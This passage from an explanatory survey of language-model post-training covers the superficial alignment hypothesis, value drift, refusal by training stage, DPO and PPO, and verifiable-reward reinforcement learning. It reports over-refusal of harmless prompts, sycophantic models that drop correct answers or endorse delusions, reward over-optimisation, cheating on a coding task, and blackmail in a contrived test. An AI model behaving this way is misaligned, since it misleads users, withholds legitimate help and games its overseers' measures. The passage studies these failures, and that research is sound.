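The power law is the most serious of these objections, but it is ambiguous. Thousands of worked maths problems might teach a model to reason, or they might teach it to apply reliably what it could already do some of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that whichever base model was better at a task stayed ahead at every size of fine-tuning set, which shows how much still depended on pre-training. Neither side had said what counts as a capability, or how few examples count as few. (The same dispute later arose over reinforcement learning.)

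### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these vague terms with a length in bits. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ as the length of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on it:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The notation C(T, δ | θ) means the same quantity when the program can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that C(T, δ) is large and C(T, δ | θ) is small for many useful tasks. For example, a program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle English, plan the steps and do the sums. If the program can use a good base model, a short prompt might be enough.

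Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper bound. The researchers therefore wrote many programs in Python and measured them. Standard software libraries and the base model's weights were free, and everything else counted. They used several kinds of program:

- Some contain a prompt with a few examples and leave the model's weights alone.
- Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers.
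- The longest contain new weights, either a small add-on called an adapter or a complete replacement set.

The first two kinds store their text in compressed form, using the model's predictions. A token to which the model assigns a high probability takes up little space. At a loss of 1.5, for example, a token takes about 2.2 bits (1.5 / ln 2).

The complexity estimates covered maths problems from GSM8K, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model has followed instructions. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. Before adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Another, of 499 bytes, raised the smaller Olmo 3's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures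 overlap with a reference translation. The models reached their best IFEval scores with larger programs, of slightly over 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny next to the terabytes of text used in pre-training.

This partly reconciles the two sides. For the larger Olmo 3, reaching 72% in maths took about half a kilobyte, reaching 78% took about 151 kilobytes, and even the largest programs hardly improved on that. Most of the ability took less than a kilobyte to bring out, as Zhou and colleagues would expect, but the last part took far more, which fits Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that a few examples aren't enough to reach peak performance.

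The researchers then compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. For the pre-trained Olmo 3 7B, the best score they could reach took a program of about 625 kilobytes in maths and 3 megabytes in instruction following. For the pre-trained SmolLM3, it took 6.2 gigabytes in maths. After post-training, increasing the program size beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference, and the researchers conclude that less than a kilobyte can be enough for strong performance.

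The evidence for superficiality is how well short programs work on the *base* models, rather than this large drop. The definition doesn't count a model's weights toward program length, so it doesn't count anything post-training put into them either. Post-training could therefore shorten the programs by adding a large body of new knowledge or by slightly changing the model's habits, and the drop doesn't show which happened.

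There are other reasons for caution:

- All the lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably loose. The 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself at 16 bits per weight, so the best program found was presumably a full replacement set of weights.
- The post-training of both model families included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the drop.
- "Post-training" here covers the whole process, so the result can't be credited to supervised fine-tuning alone.
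- The best maths score that any program got out of the pre-trained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%. None of the methods recovered those 24 points from the base model.

The last point is the best evidence in the study that post-training can teach something, though a better search might still close the gap.

### Reading out what the model represents

Program length measures how easily an ability can be elicited, but not what changes inside the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines these internal changes by comparing six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions on the simple task of judging whether a person or an AI wrote a given German text. The human texts were student chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, each paired with AI-written counterparts.

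For each model, he recorded its answer and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the truth from the model's internal state. If the probe succeeds and the answer is wrong, the model represents the information but doesn't use it.

The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the answers did not, and they often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity (d′) by 0.34. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means the ranking is backwards. A model that fell from 0 to −0.34 would rate an AI text as more AI-like than a human one about 40% of the time instead of 50%.

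Two of the models had published checkpoints from every stage, and in both the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. To find where in the network it happened, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and copied internal states from one to the other. The weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, copying the states transferred the change when they were taken at the words after the text, such as the question, but not at the text itself.

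Post-training helped on another task, in which Laubrock asked models whether statements containing "not" were true. The probes were nearly perfect for every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

The direction seems to depend on the examples. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a fine-tuning set, the model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of the chats came out reversed. It had apparently learned a cue that works for news but misleads in chats.

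Laubrock considers his results on how the model represents text largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the changes started in early layers and could make a judgement considerably better or worse, so they were more than cosmetic. Both tasks require a yes-or-no verdict on something already in the prompt, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning teaches a model to reason at length. The German texts are not public, so other researchers can fully repeat only the work on negated statements.

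### The values a model expresses

If a few thousand labelled examples can reverse a judgement, fine-tuning data might also change a model's opinions unintentionally. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes during training in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat or Alpaca. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

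The models quickly took on the attitudes of their training data. On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from Llama 3 3B by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that probability by 1 point and the probability of a supportive answer by 15. The researchers estimate that 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and did not intend to teach them views on immigration.

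Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning with two common datasets and three algorithms: PPO, DPO and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO. They report little or no change, which is a fair description of most of their results. But with one dataset, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

They attribute the generally small shifts to the datasets, in which the better and worse responses mostly take the same stance and differ in tone or length, so the model can learn little about values from them. To test this, they made 9,453 pairs in which one response supports a position and the other opposes it. When the supporting response was preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. PPO still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises drifting from the starting model. When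 they weakened that penalty, values moved more. Supervised fine-tuning therefore sets a model's values early, and later training on the usual preference data changes them little, though training on pairs with opposing stances can still change them.

The study used small models and left out pre-training, and a stance on a political question is a narrow measure of values. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result with much larger models in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an informal research update. The team took the pre-trained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released models. The two groups were very similar in how often they chose badly in ethical dilemmas, answered harmful requests, refused harmless ones and cheated on a programming task.

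The team had expected a different result and limits its claim to current Gemini models. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is irrelevant to safety. If some of the fine-tuning examples came from earlier models trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning would pass on what those models had learned from it.

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reports that deleting the examples that display an unwanted trait is often a surprisingly poor way to remove it. The traits it studied included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

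### Refusal, stage by stage

LIMA's training set had only 13 examples of the assistant partly or fully refusing a harmful request. The model still responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to miss malicious intent when it was implicit.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) compares five families of open models at successive stages. The first figure in each table cell is the share of harmful prompts, in several languages, that got an unsafe answer. The second is the share of ordinary-looking prompts that the model refused. The middle column gives results for the developer's own checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, where one was available.

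| Model | Base | After SFT | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 12.2% / 2.1% | 1.7% / 81.7% | 0.7% / 82.6% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.4% / 3.6% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 0.5% / 83.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.7% / 3.0% | 6.8% / 10.1% | 2.1% / 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% / 2.1% | – | 0.8% / 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.5% / 27.9% | – | 0.3% / 79.8% |

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that base models rarely refuse, that finished models refuse reliably, and that models learn to refuse during instruction tuning. The broad pattern holds, but the base model of Qwen3.5 already refused more than a quarter of the ordinary-looking prompts, and the base model of Apertus v1.5 was about as safe as the finished version. The timing also varies. Apertus changed during supervised fine-tuning, but Olmo 3 was no safer after that stage, and most of the change in Apertus v1.5 came after it.

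Low figures for base models are also hard to interpret, because a model that rambles neither complies nor refuses. On another refusal test, three of the five base models each gave replies that could be scored less than half the time. The second figure in each cell should be read with caution too, because the researchers judged about 20% of those prompts to be harmful after all, and an ideal model would refuse the harmful ones.

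Comparing published checkpoints can't isolate the cause, because each developer used different data, so the researchers' own training runs are more informative. They fine-tuned the Apertus base model on refusals, harmless requests with normal answers, and a large amount of general instruction data. Unsafe answers fell from 12.2% to 1.4%, while refusals of ordinary-looking prompts rose from 2.1% to 15%. The developer's own version refused 82% of those prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can evidently teach refusal by itself, and the examples determine how indiscriminately the model refuses.

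Instruction tuning may not teach a model to refuse harmful requests without enough of the right examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that one instruction-tuned Mistral model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. The model's training data is private, so nobody outside the company can say why.

To learn which requests to refuse, a model seems to need a different kind of example, preference pairs. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, supervised fine-tuning made a model's refusals more fluent but also made it refuse too many harmless requests. Adding preference pairs through DPO cut those false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

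## Preference tuning: learning which answers people prefer

Preference tuning only needs a judgement about which of two answers is better, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs a person or a model to write a good one. Judgements are often easier to collect, and they also give the model examples of what to avoid. A more basic reason for using them, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that nobody can write down a loss function for what people want from an answer, so developers train on people's choices as a stand-in.

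### From comparisons to a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes in general terms the sequence that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The developer samples two responses to a prompt x from the SFT model, and a labeller picks the better one. Here y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for any response y to x.

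Training the reward model on such pairs needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = e^r(x, y⁺) / (e^r(x, y⁺) + e^r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score means little by itself. Adding 10 to both, for example, leaves the probability unchanged.

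The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the labeller's actual choice:

L = −ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a labeller compares two answers to "Why does bread go stale?" and prefers answer A, which also explains how to soften the loaf. The scores here are invented:

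| Case | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on this pair | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 0.371 |
| After training on it | 1.7 | −0.3 | 88% | 0.127 |
| Before training, if the labeller had preferred B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 69% | 1.171 |

The Bradley–Terry model scores all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which Lambert calls a useful approximation rather than a law of nature. Suppose 60% of labellers always prefer blunt answers and 40% always prefer gentle ones. The best-fitting difference between the blunt and gentle answers' scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model would learn the same difference if every labeller chose the blunt answer 60% of the time.

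### Reward minus a penalty

In the reinforcement learning step, the developer looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x.
- π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model.
- E is the average over the training prompts and over the responses that π writes to them.
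- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same prompts and responses.
- β sets the price of moving away.

If a response has become four times as probable as it was under the SFT model, it contributes ln 4, or 1.39, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the penalty lowers its reward by 0.14. The penalty keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately, and discourages the model from giving the same high-scoring answer to every prompt.

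A model generates text by choosing discrete tokens, so the training algorithm can't trace the reward back through those choices to the weights. PPO works by trial and error instead. It compares each response's reward, after the penalty, with an estimate of the reward the model normally gets on that prompt, then makes responses above the estimate more likely and those below it less likely. It also limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version, which keeps training stable.

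### DPO: the same objective without a reward model

The objective above has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model is the SFT model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Dividing by Z(x), a sum over every possible response, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before training, the scores for the two bread answers, A and B, differed by 0.8. With β at 0.5, reweighting multiplies the odds of A over B by e^1.6, or about 5. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e^8, or nearly 3,000.

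Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because there are far too many possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the model in training π in place of π*, gives the DPO loss:

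L = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

The language model's own probabilities now serve as the reward. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

DPO is much simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and no new responses during training. A developer can train on a stored file of pairs, much as in supervised fine-tuning. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

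DPO's simplicity has drawbacks. The method learns only from the responses in its dataset, which may be quite unlike what the model would now write, whereas a reward model can score any new response, including ones that show a bad habit picked up halfway through training. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster.

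Some developers use an intermediate approach. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI included responses sampled from its own development SFT models in the preference data for OLMo 2. In iterative DPO, the developer collects new responses and judgements between rounds of training.

### Judgements from a model

A language model can also make the comparisons. In AI feedback, the developer writes principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits what it doesn't know", and asks a model which of two responses follows them better. People then supervise the comparisons only by writing the principles. Anthropic's version, from 2022, is called constitutional AI. The model's choices can train a reward model or be used directly in DPO, just as human choices can.

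Using a model to judge answers against written principles makes comparisons cheap to produce, and a developer who rewrites a principle can relabel the whole dataset overnight. But the data then reflects how that model applies the principles, along with any bias it has, such as one towards long answers.

### What the stage adds, and how much it narrows the output

Preference tuning mainly improves answers that no program can check, though according to Lambert it also helps with mathematics and coding.

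One cost is variety. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured it with the branching factor, the effective number of tokens that a model is choosing between at each step:

B = e^(H/N)

H is the entropy of the model's response, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is the number of tokens. A model that always chose each token from four equally likely options would have a branching factor of 4, and a fully predictable model would have 1. Post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

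Few developers publish the checkpoints needed to divide this between stages, but the Allen Institute does. On a story-writing task, these were the reductions for OLMo 2:

| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect on the smaller model, and DPO on the larger one. Size may not be the reason, because the two models also had different preference data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* explains that the developers sampled the models' own responses separately for each size.

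Yang and colleagues also tested a separate set of public checkpoints, in which supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then cut it to 2.17. Iterative DPO preserved more of the variety, perhaps because the model kept receiving judgements on new responses. Both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can therefore narrow a model's output, and how much each contributes depends on the training recipe.

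Whether it does harm depends on the task. On a set of science and technology questions, more random sampling lowered the score of the base version of Llama 3 70B from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered the post-trained version's score only from 78.5% to 75.9%. This is a clear benefit for exam questions, but someone who asks for ten story ideas may get ten similar ones.

The narrow paths seem to exist in the base model already. Yang and colleagues let the base model write most of each answer and had a small post-trained model supply single words where the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the beginning, sharply reduced the branching factor.

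### Sycophancy after DPO

Preference tuning can also teach a model things that nobody chose. Blank, Ying and colleagues describe one case in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand to admit a mistake. The sycophantic agreement rate is how often a model then switched to a wrong answer.

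For Olmo 3 7B, the rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. It stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

The preference data came mainly from two sources of 125,000 pairs each. For the first, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The second used a method called delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Nobody compared the two responses in these pairs. The method relies on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better and that the model being trained can learn from the difference.

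Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on different parts of this data:

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO, all pairs | 32% |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | less than half the full increase |
| SFT on the chosen responses | less than half the full increase |

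Their explanation is that Qwen3-32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO trains a model on the difference between the two. They tested this with 15 pairs of models, in which one model wrote the chosen responses and the other wrote the rejected ones. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Six other methods that train on chosen and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did.

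Reading the data would not have revealed the sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 examples. The assistant didn't abandon a right answer in any of those 11. A judging model classified about 6% of both chosen and rejected responses as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, based on an analysis of the model's internal states, didn't reduce the sycophancy.

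DPO doesn't always have this effect. Tülu 3 8B, another Allen Institute model, used only GPT-judged pairs for DPO, and its official checkpoint became slightly less sycophantic afterward. When Blank and colleagues retrained it on delta-learning pairs or on Olmo 3's preference data, its rate of sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend drawing responses from a large pool of models, or at least from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

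The study used only one kind of test, on student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It is also unclear exactly what the students learned. A tiny model that keeps its answer under pressure may only be repeating itself, so the pairs might have taught Olmo 3 to respond more to what users say, with both good and bad effects. Either way, training on data that looked harmless made the model give up correct answers more often.

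### Over-optimising a learned reward

Training against a reward model carries a different risk. The reward model is fitted to a limited number of choices, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly, including answers the reward model overrates. Lambert mentions long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the model's scores improve on new examples too, but they no longer reflect what the developer wanted.

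Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by this model, then optimised responses against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

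One way to optimise is to sample n responses and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = a/2b. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d), with its own constants.

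Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty acted much like stopping training early, and it didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall even with DPO and similar methods, which leave out the reward model.

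In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and s is the spread in quality between responses. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is much larger than the logarithm, the extra freedom mostly results in the tuned model exploiting errors in the reward model. More data raises the limit only slowly. When p is 1, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by about a quarter.

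Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge in their experiments, and the formula's dependence on M fitted well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99). A curve without the square root fitted nearly as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. They selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a model to write new ones, and they haven't yet tested the formula with human judges.

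### Why Rufus-Air puts this stage last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Amazon researchers trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air in eight stages, ending with RLHF. Most of the earlier stages use rewards that are harder to exploit, such as whether code passes its tests. RLHF comes last because a learned score for open-ended answers is the easiest reward to exploit, and the researchers wanted as little training as possible after introducing it. The last stage can still weaken what the model learned earlier, because it changes the same weights, so the researchers checked the other abilities separately.

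For preference tuning, Amazon used rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that anyone can download. It took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but didn't train on the dataset's responses or labels. Amazon collected no new human judgements, so the standard for a good answer came from the data used to train the Skywork model.

The researchers chose the prompts by trial and error. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3, a dataset with more complex requests, was too hard for the reward model to score reliably, and scientific reasoning got worse. The researchers settled on 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts and added a penalty for overlong answers.

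On Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended requests, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks monitored during the stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The official GLM-4.5-Air, which shares the same base model, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

### From a judge's score to human values

People often describe preference tuning as aligning a model with human values. What it does directly is raise a judge's score, and the larger claim requires several further steps:

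1. Training raises the reward model's score.
2. Labellers would prefer the responses that now score higher.
3. Users want what the labellers prefer.
4. What users prefer in the moment agrees with what they value.

Developers can confirm the first step in any training run. Gao and colleagues' curves show that the second holds up to a point. Rufus-Air's results also give it some support. The judge on Arena-Hard was Claude Sonnet 4 rather than the Skywork reward model used in training, so the gains weren't just a quirk of the Skywork model. But both judges are language models and may share some preferences that people don't have.

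The third step depends on the instructions that labellers receive. In 2023, some chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert argues that the refusals came from the developers' data guidelines, which set the balance between safety and helpfulness, rather than from the training method.

OpenAI had trouble with the fourth step in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it. The model enthusiastically agreed with one user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Lambert's *Lecture 9* dates the release to 25 April and the withdrawal to 28 April. Before the release, the new version had done well on benchmarks, and users in comparison tests had preferred it. Lambert recounts that expert testers said it "felt off", but that OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. A more accurate model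 of those users' preferences would not have prevented this, because they preferred the worse version.

Using a single score also raises the question of whose values it can represent. In the example of blunt and gentle answers, the reward model always gives a lower score to the answer that 40% of the labellers prefer, and it has no way to record that they disagree with the majority.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that preference tuning, if not taken too far, produces answers that score better with judges like those used in training. Testing the larger claim requires measures that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Blank and colleagues use one such measure, counting how often a model abandons a correct answer.

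## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: new ability or better selection

Preference tuning depends on a judge whose scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of these checks. Developers use it to improve models' reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably.

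In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat RLHF and RLVR as forms of one method that differ mainly in what the reward means. In RLVR the reward is often 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one, and the model receives it only at the end. A model may write 5,000 tokens of working and get back one number, which doesn't show where the working went wrong.

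### GRPO with eight attempts

PPO's estimate of the reward that a model normally gets on a prompt usually comes from a second trained network. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without that network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the estimate. The advantage of attempt i, which has reward rᵢ, is

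Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε)

r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433.

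| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

The rarer a result is within its group, the larger its advantage:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
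| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group and point out that it affects exactly the problems from which the model has most to learn. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time. Problems that the model always solves give no signal either.

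Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose all eight attempts are right, but one loses 0.01 for being slightly too long. Its advantage is −2.65, the same as if it were the only wrong attempt in the group. The coding company Cursor therefore left the division out when it trained its Composer 2 model, as the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains.

### Stating the dispute with pass@k

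Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger set of n attempts, of which c are right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the eight attempts above, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

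Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large k measures roughly what it can reach at all. Training can move the two in opposite directions, as in this invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

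The trained model is nearly three times as likely to be right first time, but it has lost problem B altogether.

On the selection view, RLVR makes a model reliably produce answers that it could already find. Pass@1 should then rise, while pass@k at large k stays level or falls. On the new-ability view, the whole curve should rise. (The "base model" in these comparisons is whatever checkpoint the reinforcement learning started from. It has sometimes had plenty of post-training already, and "starting model" is a safer name for it in those cases.)

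### Evidence for selection

Yue and colleagues drew attention to the selection view in 2025 with a study that sampled models many times per problem before and after RLVR. According to Cai and colleagues' summary of the results, standard RLVR often raised pass@1 but not pass@k at large k, which it sometimes lowered.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved 60% of them within 4 attempts, 91% within 16 and all 29 within 64. This is clear evidence of selection, although the problems were not very hard for the original model, which already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single random attempt.

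In a related model, much of the early gain came from formatting rather than better mathematics. Before training, 9% of its responses put the answer in the required wrapper, and 5% were both correct and wrapped. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 17.5%, but accuracy changed much less when marking ignored the wrapper. Du and colleagues got about the same result without training the model, by adding to its internal state a few directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened. These directions mostly corresponded to formatting such as step breaks.

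In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 maths problems before and after 200 steps of RLVR, at a cost of about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, and pass@4 to pass@16 by about 4.8. But at 64 attempts, the original model solved 20 problems and the trained one 19, and Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result. A difference of one problem in thirty could easily be luck, as Verma more or less concedes, so the fall proves little. It is more telling that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the original had failed to solve.

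Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that training on random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct, can improve reasoning in Qwen models, though not in other families. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) offers a hypothesis. A model samples its most probable answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers most often too. If the training problems are all of one kind and the model's most probable answers are usually right, random rewards could make it answer correctly more often.

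If that is correct, some of the improvement in published RLVR runs may have little to do with the checking program. It is also a reason to treat the evidence above with caution, because Du and colleagues and Verma all used Qwen models.

### Evidence for new ability

*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, reports a counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning only improves selection. Databricks trained GLM-4.5-Air to answer questions by searching large document collections over many steps. One version was trained only to write reports from biomedical abstracts, which were scored by how many of the required points they covered. After three rounds of training, a single attempt by this version scored as well as the starting model's best of eight, and the better of two attempts beat the starting model's best of sixteen.

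Databricks infers that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in sixteen. The scores don't establish this, because they are averages of partial credit. A model that covered a few more points in every report would produce the same curves.

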